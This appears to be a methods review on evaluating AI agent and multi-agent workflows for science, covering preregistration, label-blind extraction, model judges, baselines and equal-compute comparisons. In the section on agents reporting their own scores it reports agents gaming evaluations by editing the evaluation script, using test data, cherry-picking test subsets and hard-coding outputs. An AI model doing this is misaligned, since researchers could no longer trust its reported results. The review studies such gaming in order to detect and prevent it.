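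Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that the problem is worse with AI agents, because another run takes seconds and costs pennies, and abandoned runs don't appear in the paper. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number just seen, in 2,430 versions of the same experiment that varied the model family, system prompt, question, treatment of outliers and other choices. Depending on the version, the models showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present them as a robustness check.

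The choice of harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, can also change which model scores higher. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and harness on 98 tasks from experimental science. GLM-5.3-Flash beat Gemini 3.5 Flash 47.0 to 22.1 in the Claude Code harness but lost 32.9 to 37.6 in Codex. A team that tries both harnesses and reports only one can support either ranking.

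Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data. Clinical researchers have long had to do a form of it. Psychologists adopted it during a crisis over findings that did not replicate. In a large project published in 2015, 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with preregistration reducing selective reporting, although researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

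Vaccaro proposes a template in which researchers report the exact model version, the full prompts, the retry limits and how they handle refusals. They also report the history of pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried. This history matters a great deal for multi-agent workflows because their builders may spend months adjusting roles and instructions.

Vaccaro is writing about behavioural experiments, and considers ordinary machine-learning benchmarks better protected because their test sets and metrics are standard. A new benchmark for multi-agent science has less of this protection if the same team builds the panel, the scoring and the workflow, as Wang and Buehler did.

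Preregistration is more important when anyone can rerun an experiment for a dollar, because the low cost makes it easier to search for a favourable result. Publishing the code helps others repeat the reported analysis, but it doesn't show how many alternatives the team tried first. Any single declared set-up is somewhat arbitrary, so a team can instead declare a set of prompts and models in advance, along with the rule for combining their results, and then report all the results.

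### How strong is the declaration?

The weakest form of declaration is a statement in the finished paper that the rules were set in advance. *SciMARS* (2026), a study of a multi-agent system, reports excluding all 64 visualization tasks from a 102-task benchmark before evaluation, and makes no claims about the full benchmark. Readers have to trust that the exclusion came first. But it removes an entire category and keeps all 38 machine-graded tasks, which leaves less room for manipulation than choosing individual tasks to drop.

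A private version history is somewhat better. It protects a team against its faulty memory, but the team can still alter the dates or show only one of several histories.

A public time stamp, such as one from the OSF registry, proves that the plan existed by a certain date, but not that it existed before the scores. A team can run everything first and then register the winning analysis. If the team publishes only a hash of its plan, it can also publish hashes of five plans and later reveal whichever one worked. Publishing the full plan from the start, instead of a hash, avoids this.

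In the strongest arrangement, an outside party holds the labels and runs the scoring. The team hands over its workflow and its rules, and cannot score anything beforehand. For retrospective panels, the outside party should also choose the cases, following the declared inclusion rule, after it receives the workflow. Hiding the labels is not enough for these panels because anyone can look up which regions had epidemics.

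Wang and Buehler write that their panels, comparators, scoring code and statistical tests "were fixed before scoring". The main text mentions no outside registration, so a reader cannot check this. They also write that the main artifacts were "frozen before manuscript drafting", which is a weaker condition, since a team could score a panel many times before it starts writing. Readers can use the artifact hashes to detect later changes, but not to determine when the rules were chosen. There is no sign that the team chose them late, but a reader could not tell from the paper if it had.

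### What may be learned from the data

Testers can declare a procedure for choosing weights or thresholds in advance, rather than the numbers themselves, as long as the procedure never uses the cases it is about to score. In Wang and Buehler's task on scientific paradigm shifts, the program sets aside each of 16 pairs in turn, chooses the weights and threshold using the other 15, and scores the pair it set aside. The 15 pairs are the training fold, and choosing weights using only that fold is called fold-internal selection.

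Choosing a channel after seeing the results can make pure noise look accurate. Suppose a team has 12 matched pairs and 20 candidate channels, none of which carries any information. Each channel orders each pair correctly half the time, so the chance that a given channel gets at least nine pairs right is 299/4,096, or 7.3%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is $1-(1-0.073)^{20}$, or 78%. A team that picks the best channel on the whole panel will usually report an accuracy of 75% or more. If it instead picks the best channel on 11 pairs and tests it on the twelfth, the expected accuracy is 50%.

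The rule applies to anything the team adjusts, including prompts, the number of agents and the choice of channels. A program can repeat its selection from scratch in every fold. Changes made by hand need separate development cases, because a developer who has read all 12 cases cannot forget them.

Setting pairs aside also gives no protection if the weights are constants, because each case gets the same score whichever pair the program sets aside. For the disease task, Wang and Buehler used fixed weights, such as 0.20 for each detected channel and 0.15 for an early climate signal. Protection then depends entirely on whether the people who chose these weights had already seen how other values performed on the panel.

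When the weights vary between folds, scores from different folds may be on slightly different scales. The two scores in a pair come from the same weights, but AUROC also compares cases from different folds, so the program should put the scores on a common scale using a declared rule.

### Extracting evidence without knowing the labels

Many scientific benchmarks begin with a person or agent reading papers and recording whether each channel shows a signal. This reader should not know which cases are positive. A reader who knows that a region had an epidemic will look harder for an early warning in its climate records and be more willing to count a doubtful one.

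Suppose four channels carry no information about whether a case is an outbreak or a control. In each channel, 35% of cases clearly show a signal, 35% clearly don't, and 30% are ambiguous. An extractor who knows the labels records a signal in the ambiguous outbreaks and no signal in the ambiguous controls. Each channel then shows a signal in 65% of outbreaks and 35% of controls, which gives an AUROC of 0.65 instead of 0.50. If the channels are independent, adding up all four gives an AUROC of 0.80. This is 0.15 higher than any single channel, so biased extraction can look like a benefit of combining complementary evidence.

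Blinding a language model is harder than hiding a column of labels, because the model may recognise a famous planet by name. Testers can replace names with codes, remove documents written after the outcome, use a separate session for extraction, and take measurements from raw data. Wang and Buehler took the evidence for their planet task from catalogues and follow-up papers, which often state whether the candidate turned out to be a planet. Their main text does not mention blinding the extractors. For the paradigm-shift task, they say that the agents did not directly assign labels, but the agents could still have known them.

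If full blinding is impossible, a second extractor can work from redacted documents on a sample of cases. If the first extractor found more signals than the second among positives but not among controls, knowing the labels probably influenced the first extractor.

### Scripts, rubrics and model judges

A script is the safest way to score an answer that has a definite form. In *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), which tests how agents choose experiments, the discovery test for one enzyme-engineering campaign requires at least 190 successful designs and at least 175 families. Anyone who applies these thresholds to the same designs will reach the same verdict.

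Scripts work less well when several methods are valid or the answer is an argument. Zhang and colleagues consider them highly suitable for information retrieval and structured computation, but only moderately suitable for scientific workflows, which require interpretation and justified assumptions. Their rubric is a list of criteria with points for each. Experts write it, and a language model applies it without knowing which model produced the work.

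Their published example suggests that rubrics and scripts overlap more than this contrast implies. The agent must decide which of five explanations best accounts for differences in the stability of ruthenium oxide catalysts. Half of the 100 points are for auditing the data and reconstructing numbers, and most of these require exact counts or values within a stated tolerance. For example, one ratio must be within 0.5% of 64.42. A script could award most of these points more consistently than a model. The judge is needed mainly to assess how fairly the agent compared the explanations.

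The judge in *SciWorkBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, also came first as a contestant, with 57.38 points to 57.31 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. Removing the contestants' names does not stop a judge from favouring reasoning that resembles its own, and with a gap of 0.07 points even a slight preference could decide the order. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on real requests from scientists, has a similar weakness because two of its three judges are also contestants. The judges' scores were 1.0 point apart, and no human graded any run to show which judge was closest to a human's grade.

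Testers who use a model as a judge should declare its version, its prompt, the rubric, and how they will handle refusals and disagreements between judges. They should also compare its scores with those of human experts, and check that it does not give high scores to fluent answers that ignore the data.

### Reruns, missing results and fixed denominators

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) combines scripts with a model judge. Agents must reproduce a key experiment from each of 93 papers, using specialised scientific software. After an agent submits its work, the evaluator deletes the results, restores the code in a clean environment without internet access, and runs it again. Only files from this rerun can earn points, so an agent gains nothing by copying a number from the paper into its report.

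Scripts check properties such as units and numerical tolerances, and GPT-5.6-sol judges the criteria that need scientific interpretation. The agents see neither the 3,168 criteria nor their weights. Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 1, and the weights within a task add up to 1. The task score is the weighted sum of these scores, so a criterion with a weight of 0.05 that scores 0.5 adds 0.025.

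A full reproduction requires a score strictly above 0.9. Before admitting a task, the builders also scored successful, partial and invalid attempts to check that the rubric distinguished between them.

Every method's average covers all 93 tasks, and a missing result counts as zero. This fixed denominator prevents a method from improving its average by crashing on hard tasks. If a method finishes only 50 tasks and gets 40 of them right, it has succeeded on 43% of the benchmark, but a team that dropped the unfinished tasks could report 80%. If the judge's own tools break, however, Wu and colleagues repair the tools and grade the work again.

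The rule for handling refusals can change a model's rank. Fable 5.1 refused 11 of the 93 tasks, which the weaker Opus 5 then attempted under the benchmark's rules. With Opus 5's answers included, Fable 5.1 came second with 58.2%. If Opus 5 earned its usual average of 52.5% on those tasks, counting the refusals as zero would lower the score to about 52%, behind GPT-5.6-sol at 55.1%. Either policy is reasonable, because including the fallback answers measures the service a user would get and counting refusals as zero measures the model alone.

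Counting a missing result as zero can inflate AUROC. A control that scores zero ranks at the bottom, where controls belong, so a method that crashed on every control could get a perfect AUROC. Testers should instead rank missing positives at the bottom and missing controls at the top.

### When the agent reports its own score

Agents can also make choices after seeing the results. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, asked agents to improve published machine-learning models for scientific tasks. In a pilot with 12 tasks, severe gaming occurred on five. Agents reported results for only a favourable part of the test set, used test data to choose a model, changed the evaluation script, or hard-coded the final outputs. Some of the original repositories had unclear metrics or no fixed data splits, which made these shortcuts easier.

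Zhong and colleagues then divided the work among three agents. One did the research using only training and validation data, a second scored its work on the hidden test set, and a third audited the record for misconduct. The auditors flagged none of these runs, though they had caught every known case of cheating in the pilot records. A multi-agent workflow needs the same separation because one agent can pass a shortcut to the others.

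### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist requires

A scoring rule fixed in advance can still measure the wrong thing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help benchmark builders find such faults. Its requirements cover tasks, outcomes and reporting.

An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Builders should therefore specify tool versions, clear leftover data between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and freeze the environment. They should also check that the task is solvable, ideally with an automatic reference solution.

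When a benchmark scores outcomes, a passing score should mean that the agent succeeded. People should check the test cases, and builders who use a model as a judge should provide evidence of its accuracy, consistency and agreement with humans. Reports should state what the benchmark measures, estimate the effect of known flaws, give statistical significance and include suitable baselines.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with tasks in seven, with outcomes in seven and with reporting in all ten. In the airline section of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, 38% of the tasks were impossible by design, and an agent passed them if it left the database unchanged. An agent that returned empty replies therefore scored 38% and beat one based on GPT-4o. Errors can also make agents look worse than they are. On OSWorld, a test of computer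 use, changes to outside websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, and one agent's score in that section was 28 percentage points too low.

The checklist applies to the benchmark, so it does little to restrain teams that use the benchmark. Even on a flawless benchmark, a team can report the best of many attempts without correcting for how many it made.

### Room for unexpected discoveries

Some researchers worry that fixed rules would penalise the unexpected discoveries that make automated science worthwhile. For example, before Anthropic's agents found the ART enzyme system, nobody could have named "evenly spaced repeats beside a reverse transcriptase" as a success criterion.

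The rules restrict what testers may claim but leave the agents free to search. Results that follow the declared plan are confirmatory, and everything else is exploratory. Suppose a team notices after scoring that its workflow did especially well on outbreaks spread by ticks. It can report this as exploratory, then declare it as a hypothesis and test it on new outbreaks. The original panel cannot confirm the hypothesis, because the hypothesis came from that panel's results. As Vaccaro points out, a surprise that survives such a test is more credible than one that researchers present as if they had expected it.

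A declared plan may also turn out to be poor. The team can then report the declared analysis alongside a better one and explain the change. If the team expects to adjust the plan, it can declare the conditions for doing so, for example that it will switch to harder cases if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

Testers can set grading rules in advance even for a discovery that nobody foresaw. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a benchmark for open-ended discovery, awards three points for comparing an explanation with a simple model, three for a control that contains no signal, and four for testing a competing explanation. These criteria reward good evidence whatever the discovery is, so an agent could earn all ten points for a trivial finding. Testers still need experts to judge importance, and the experts can grade the findings without knowing which system produced them.

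## Scripted baselines and summary comparators: giving simpler methods the same information

Once testers have fixed the cases and the scoring, they can choose the comparators. The simplest are scripted baselines, which apply a fixed rule or standard method without any agent, and summary comparators, which combine all the extracted evidence about a case in one step, such as a sum. For a workflow that predicts outbreaks from several channels, testers could arrange them like this:

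| Comparator | Example | What the workflow rules out by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A random ranking | The workflow was guessing |
| Best single channel | Ranking regions by climate alone | One channel explains the whole result |
| Standard scripted method | A health agency's usual risk formula | Existing tools already do as well |
| Tuned standard method | The same formula with weights fitted to development cases | The existing tool only needed adjusting |
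| Summary comparator | The sum of every extracted feature | The evidence was enough, however simply combined |

The lowest comparator should be the best method that ignores the evidence about the individual case. A random ranking has an average AUROC of 0.5, but on other metrics a trivial answer can score far higher. For example, if one region in 200 has an outbreak, a program that always answers "no outbreak" is right 99.5% of the time.

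Testers should choose the best single channel on development cases. If they choose it on the test cases, luck will inflate the baseline's score, and a good workflow may lose to it unfairly.

### The equal-information rule

A summary comparator must receive every feature that the workflow uses, in the same detail, including dates, confidence values and which channels had no data.

In an invented example, four regions had outbreaks and four control regions did not. For each region, one yes/no flag records whether the climate suited mosquitoes and another records whether a survey found any. The workflow also uses the date of the first signal, which the table gives in weeks before the evidence cutoff.

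| Region | Climate | Mosquitoes | Weeks since first signal | Sum of flags | Flags plus weeks ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Outbreak 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Outbreak 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Outbreak 4 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Control 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Control 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Control 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Control 4 | 0 | 0 | none (0) | 0 | 0 |

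The four outbreaks and four controls form sixteen outbreak-control pairs. With the flags alone, outbreaks 1 and 2 each tie with control 1 and score above the other three controls, for 3.5 correct pairs each, counting a tie as half. Outbreaks 3 and 4 each score below control 1, tie with controls 2 and 3, and score above control 4, for 2 correct pairs each. The AUROC is 11/16, or 0.69. With the date added, outbreaks 1 and 2 score above every control, and outbreaks 3 and 4 score below only control 1. The AUROC rises to 14/16, or 0.88.

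Suppose that a coordinated workflow, with one agent for climate, one for mosquitoes and one for dates, also scores 0.88. This only matches the sum that includes the date, so the exchange between the agents has added nothing to the score. The workflow does score 0.19 higher than the sum of the flags alone, but that gain comes from the date, which separates regions that the flags leave tied.

The workflow beats the best single channel. Each flag alone has an AUROC of 0.63, and the date alone has 0.75. Combining the evidence therefore helps, but one line of arithmetic combines it equally well, so the result does not show that agents are needed.

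A comparator can have all the information and still be weak if its inputs are poorly weighted. Dividing the weeks by ten was a choice, and without it the weeks outweigh the flags in the sum and the AUROC falls to 0.75, the same as for the date alone. Testers should therefore declare the weights in advance or fit them to development cases.

It is easy to drop confidence values when passing agents' outputs to the comparator. If a mosquito agent reports 90% confidence in a signal in one region and 55% in another, but the comparator receives only "yes" for both, it cannot rank one above the other. The workflow can, because it has the percentages, so it will seem to reason better.

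The meaning of a tie between the sum and the workflow also depends on who extracted the features. If agents read the papers and recorded the flags, a tie shows that exchanging results after extraction added nothing on this panel, but not that a script could have read the papers. Agents may also have exchanged results during extraction. If the mosquito agent searched harder in regions flagged by the climate agent, the sum's score already includes any benefit from that exchange. To measure that benefit, testers would have to repeat the extraction with isolated agents.

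Hints in a prompt count as information too. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested ShinkaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs to improve a score. One task was to fit 26 circles into a square while making the sum of their radii as large as possible. With the default prompt, which gives the best known result and suggests where to put the larger circles, ShinkaEvolve reached its developers' published result in all three runs, compared with one of three when the prompt had few hints. Six runs are not many, but a rival system tested without the hints would clearly have risked losing unfairly.

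The way people state a problem can matter even more. On a problem about an uncertainty inequality, every method that Gideoni and colleagues tested lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. They then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. The second improvement was about twenty times the first and came from the people who rewrote the problem. If only one system had received the new formulation, its search method would have looked much better than the others.

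### How much tuning explains

A tuned baseline is especially important when agents improve existing software, because the agents may only be finding better settings. Zhong and colleagues examined this possibility with Agent4Sci, their testbed of 25 tasks from 20 published benchmarks in 11 scientific fields. For each benchmark, they reproduced the best published model. An agent then had eight GPUs and twelve hours to improve on it.

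Reproducing the baseline greatly reduced Claude Opus 4.6's apparent improvement on GTPBD, a benchmark for mapping terraced farmland. The original paper reports a baseline score of 57.16, but the reproduction scored 69.87 because the released test set lacks images from five countries with difficult terrain. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.41, which is 28% above the published baseline but only 5% above the reproduced one.

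Over all 20 benchmarks, the mean improvement was 10.4% for Opus 4.6, 9.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.4% for GPT-5.4. At least one agent beat the baseline on every benchmark, but this counts only the best of four agents each time. Opus by itself fell below the baseline on two benchmarks. Its median improvement was 5.6%, lower than its mean because two very large gains raise the mean.

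For six of the benchmarks, Zhong and colleagues also ran a search-only version. Opus had the same GPUs and time but could only search over hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Standard search algorithms picked the values. Opus could not change the model's structure or its loss, the quantity that training is meant to minimise.

| Benchmark | Task | Gain with full freedom | Gain with search only |
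|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT | Classifying changing objects in the sky | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DART-Eval | Predicting activity from DNA sequences | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD | Removing noise from dark-matter data | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| CheMixHub | Predicting properties of chemical mixtures | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench | Finding landforms in images of Mars | 46.4% | 4.3% |
| PFDelta | Calculating power flow in electricity grids | 64.4% | 4.6% |

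Search accounts for a little under half of the gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, and for less than an eighth on the last three benchmarks. Tuning therefore cannot explain the largest gains. Ten of the 20 baselines were also already tuned in their original papers, so the agents were not just correcting poorly chosen defaults.

Ruling out tuning does not show that the gains came from scientific insight, however. On Mars-Bench, Opus replaced the program that detects volcanic cones with Faster R-CNN, a well-known detector two years older than the one it replaced, and the detection score rose from 16.5 to 30.4. A script that tried a handful of well-known detectors might have made the same swap, but Agent4Sci does not include such a comparator. Zhong and colleagues attribute most of the gains to ordinary engineering. Each agent worked alone, so the experiment also gives no evidence about coordination,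 but a team of agents given the same tasks would need the same search-only comparison.

Tuning can sometimes account for everything an agent achieves. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of improving the training of a small language model. Each method had three runs, with 24 hours of GPU time per run. The score measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. The starting settings scored about 0.991.

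TPE, a standard algorithm that favours settings similar to those that have worked so far, reached 0.9768 by adjusting 14 hyperparameters. An Opus 4.6 agent that was free to rewrite the training code reached 0.9770. The difference is about a tenth of the typical spread between runs. If random search, which scored a worse 0.9873, had been the only baseline, the agent would have looked impressive.

Opus 4.6 far outperformed hyperparameter search in Agent4Sci but only matched it in the study by Ferreira and colleagues. One likely reason is that the largest gains in Agent4Sci came from replacing a component or changing the loss, and the training code in the other study may have had fewer parts worth replacing. Ferreira and colleagues got their best result, 0.9739, from a hybrid in which a search algorithm proposes settings and Opus revises about 30% of them. A strong baseline can therefore be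 useful as part of the workflow as well as a comparison for it.

### Gains that disappeared

A 2018 study in *Nature* reported that a deep neural network with 13,451 adjustable parameters predicted where aftershocks would occur with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Coulomb stress, the classical measure. *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network* (Mignan and Broccardo, 2019) reported the same AUROC of 0.85 using a two-parameter logistic regression, a standard formula for turning measurements into a probability.

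The regression's only input was the sum of the absolute values of the stress components, which the network had received separately. The gain over Coulomb stress therefore came from a better measure of the stress, which a simple sum provided. A second regression, using only the distance from the earthquake's rupture and the fault's average slip, scored 0.86.

A longer dispute concerns the prediction of gene activity. Biologists can switch a gene on or off and measure how this changes the activity of thousands of others. Foundation models trained on millions of cells might predict these changes without an experiment. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five of these models and two other deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

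One dataset covered the activation of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The deep models trained on all the single genes and 62 of the pairs, then predicted the other 62. The additive baseline adds the two single-gene effects. If activating gene A raises a third gene's activity by 0.5 on a logarithmic scale and activating gene B raises it by 0.2, the baseline predicts a rise of 0.7 for the pair. It uses no data from pairs, so it had less information than the deep models. Every deep model still had a substantially larger error than the baseline, averaged over five random splits of the data.

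None of the deep models found gene interactions better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells. In an interaction, two genes together have an effect that their separate effects would not suggest. Adding the separate effects cannot reveal interactions, so a more complex model might have helped here.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested the models on gene perturbations absent from the training data. No deep model consistently beat the average of the training data. The most accurate method was a linear model also trained on perturbation data from another cell line. As with the aftershocks, better information improved accuracy more than a more complicated model did.

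Earlier papers reported better results for some of these models, partly because they used easier comparisons. In one, the linear baseline appears to have predicted no change for every unseen gene. Other groups have since confirmed that simple baselines do well. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) found that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. *Systema* reports that two kinds of average did about as well as three established models on data from ten experiments.

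The argument is now largely about metrics. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* attributes the poor results mostly to how the models were scored. This is plausible because, if most perturbations affect cells in similar ways, predicting the average response can score well on overall error without distinguishing one gene from another. A review of the field, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, considers the question open and recommends choosing metrics to suit the intended use.

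*A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) may explain the weak results. It found that the predictors it studied were reliable when the response was close to one in the training data. A model with that limitation would predict poorly the results of the experiments that biologists most want to skip.

Weak baselines are the norm in at least one field. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed articles claiming that machine learning outperformed a standard numerical method at solving equations for fluids. They judged that 60 of the 76 articles (79%) used a weak baseline.

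### Beating a good tool

Even beating a strong scripted method does not show which part of an agent system produced the improvement. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes a system built around the steps of the scientific method. One agent forms a hypothesis, predicts the result, writes code and tests it, and a second agent suggests a new way to see the problem when progress stalls. Smith used the system to write an algorithm that finds the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. Across 132 proteins, the algorithm had a mean AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, and it ran 11 times faster.

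To test whether the scientific-method loop was responsible for the result, Smith asked the same model for complete programs in single attempts, without the loop, and kept the best. On a separate genomic benchmark, that program and the best one from the loop scored within 0.002 of each other. The model could already write a good algorithm, and choosing the best of several attempts was enough to find one. Comparison with STREME was a fair test of whether the new algorithm was useful, but testing the system that produced it required a comparator that used the same model.

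### When a baseline is strong enough

Testers can set a reasonable limit on the number of baselines before they score anything, so that a workflow can pass even though critics could always demand a stronger baseline. Because no test can cover every possible baseline, a claim of superiority should name the methods that the workflow beat.

The comparators should include the method specialists normally use and a summary comparator with all the workflow's information. Each tunable method should get as many trials on the development cases as the workflow got, though testers can stop sooner if tuning no longer helps. For example, they might stop when the last 20 trials have together improved the development score by less than the smallest difference they declared would count as a gain. Matching the tuning effort doesn't fully match compute, because methods also differ in how much compute they use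 on each case.

Testers should also ask each method's developers whether they are using it correctly. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did this for the models in their study. The developers of one model sent a correction, but it made the results worse, so the published comparison uses the original code.

A stopping point for adding baselines also protects the workflow from bad luck. Suppose a workflow and ten baselines are equally good and only chance separates their scores. Each of the eleven is equally likely to come first, so there is a ten in eleven chance that at least one baseline beats the workflow. A critic who keeps adding baselines until one wins is making the same mistake as a builder who tries many versions of a workflow and reports the best.

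If someone thinks of a better baseline later, they can still run it on the frozen panel. A narrow win would need confirmation on new cases, because whoever designed the baseline may have known the earlier results. A formula as simple as Mignan and Broccardo's needs less confirmation, since its two parameters leave little room for overfitting.

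## Single-agent comparators with equal compute

A workflow may beat every script and sum without benefiting from exchange between its agents, because one agent might have done as well alone. Comparing the team with a single agent tests this, provided that both have the same tools, information and stated compute budget. With a larger budget, the team may win just by doing more work.

Teams tend to use more compute than single agents, even if nobody intends it. Every agent has to read the brief, agents write messages that other agents must read, and a planner or final editor adds calls that a lone agent does not need. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team. The single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, and the teams took between 11 and 44.

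### What to hold equal

"The same budget" can mean several things. Suppose that one agent makes 20 calls to a model, one after another, while each of four agents in a team makes 12 calls, all four working at once (the figures are invented):

| Resource | One agent | Team | Team's spending relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 20,000 | 30,000 | 1.5 |
| Tokens read and written | 420,000 | 930,000 | 2.2 |
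| Calls | 20 | 48 | 2.4 |
| Money, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written | $1.00 | $2.10 | 2.1 |
| Time, in successive calls | 20 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Experiments | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |

If the single agent gets the same spending limit as the multi-agent team, it can do the whole job twice. If it gets the same amount of time, it has to stop after 12 of its 20 calls. Their experiment budgets are already equal, although the team wrote 50% more text.

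Matching written tokens favours teams because it leaves out their repeated reading, whereas matching all tokens favours the single agent. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, found that a customer-service agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Even if a written token cost eight times as much as one read, reading would make up 57/65, or 88%, of the bill. They matched written tokens, including hidden reasoning, so that the same prompt would not count against the team each time an agent read it.

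Giving both systems the same number of calls favours the one that does more in each call. A limit on money makes the comparison depend on model prices and favours a team that assigns easy roles to a cheap model. A limit on time favours agents that work in parallel, and a limit on experiments favours the system that reasons longest before running each one.

The best resource to match is usually the one that users of the workflow will run short of. A laboratory that pays thousands of dollars per experiment should match the number of experiments, and a company that answers a million questions a day should match dollar cost. Testers should declare the choice in advance and report the other quantities too, since a win that holds under several measures is much more convincing. They should also report how much each method used, because two methods with the same limit may use very different amounts.

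### Voting as the minimum comparator

Self-consistency is the simplest way to use a team's compute on a single agent. Testers ask one model the same question several times, with some randomness in its replies, and take the most common answer. If a team cannot beat this, testers have not shown that its agents' exchanges are worth the compute they use.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If five attempts are independent, the majority is right with probability

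$$0.6^5 + 5(0.6^4)(0.4) + 10(0.6^3)(0.4^2) = 0.68.$$

Voting has added eight percentage points without any discussion. On a question that the model gets right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 32%, because voting amplifies whichever answer the model tends to give. Real attempts also share the model's systematic errors, so the gain is generally smaller than the formula suggests.

Many scientific outputs are not single answers that can be put to a vote. If the task is to score regions for outbreak risk, testers can average the five scores for each region. For designing a protein or writing a program, they can generate several candidates and keep the one that does best on development data. One agent may also do better by spending the whole budget in a single long session, so testers should try both separate runs and one long session on development cases, then run the stronger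 option on the frozen panel.

### The data processing argument

There is a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well as a team. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base it on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context available to a single agent (including its earlier reasoning), and $M$ the messages that a team derives from $C$. The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ is the amount by which knowing $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Since the messages depend on the answer only through the context,

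$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M).$$

Anyone who has $C$ can write the same messages and answer from them exactly as the team would. The best possible method that uses $C$ therefore makes no more errors than the best possible method that uses only $M$.

In planet-hunting, for example, the dips in starlight caused by a planet are all equally deep, while those caused by an eclipsing pair of stars often alternate between deep and shallow. Suppose each of two dips is independently equally likely to be deep or shallow, and the signal is a planet exactly when they match. An agent that sees both dips knows the answer. If it tells a colleague about only one of them, the colleague can do no better than chance.

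The theorem compares the best possible use of the context with the best possible use of the messages, and real models fall short of both. A table of ten thousand prices contains the highest price, but an agent that reads the whole table may overlook it. A message giving only that price adds no information, but the receiver no longer has to search for it. The theorem therefore favours a real single agent only if that agent uses its context perfectly, or close to it.

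The argument also assumes that the messages come from material the single agent has. If another agent has searched a database that the single agent has not, its message contains something new. Scientific agents search constantly, so for them the theorem mostly applies to the work done after the evidence is gathered.

### Testing the argument

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on questions that require several linked facts, from two collections called FRAMES and MuSiQue. They compared one agent with five kinds of team, using four models and a limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps and each agent passes its result to the next. In the debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other. In the ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer. These are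 the average accuracies across all models and both collections:

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent has the highest average at every budget except the smallest, which leaves almost no room to reason. The debate and the ensemble nearly match it at the 10,000-token budget, but they use many more tokens. With the Qwen3 model on MuSiQue, the single agent stopped after an average of 1,462 tokens and scored 27.1%. The debate used 4,465 and scored 24.4%, and the ensemble used 6,230 and scored 24.5%.

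One exception to this result is Gemini-2.5-Pro on MuSiQue with a limit of 5,000, where debate scored 47.0% and the ordinary single agent 41.9%. The single agent reached 45.5%, within the debate score's margin of error, when given a longer prompt with instructions to compare interpretations of the question before answering. Some of the published margins do not contain their own scores, so small differences in these results deserve little weight.

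The limits also did not reliably control the Gemini models' thinking. Google describes the thinking budget as a guide, and the models sometimes exceeded it. On FRAMES, with Gemini-2.5-Pro and a nominal limit of 100 tokens, the reported thinking was 281 tokens for the sequential team and 84 for the single agent. The team scored 65.4% and the single agent 36.8%, but the team used more than three times as many reported thinking tokens.

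Even the reported counts are hard to interpret. At a limit of 10,000 tokens, the reported thinking tokens for Gemini-2.5-Flash on MuSiQue averaged 1,687, but the visible reasoning came to only about 359, barely more than the 354 at a limit of 1,000. The higher count could be right if the model does reasoning that it doesn't display, but outsiders cannot check. Testers who use such a model should at least log both figures.

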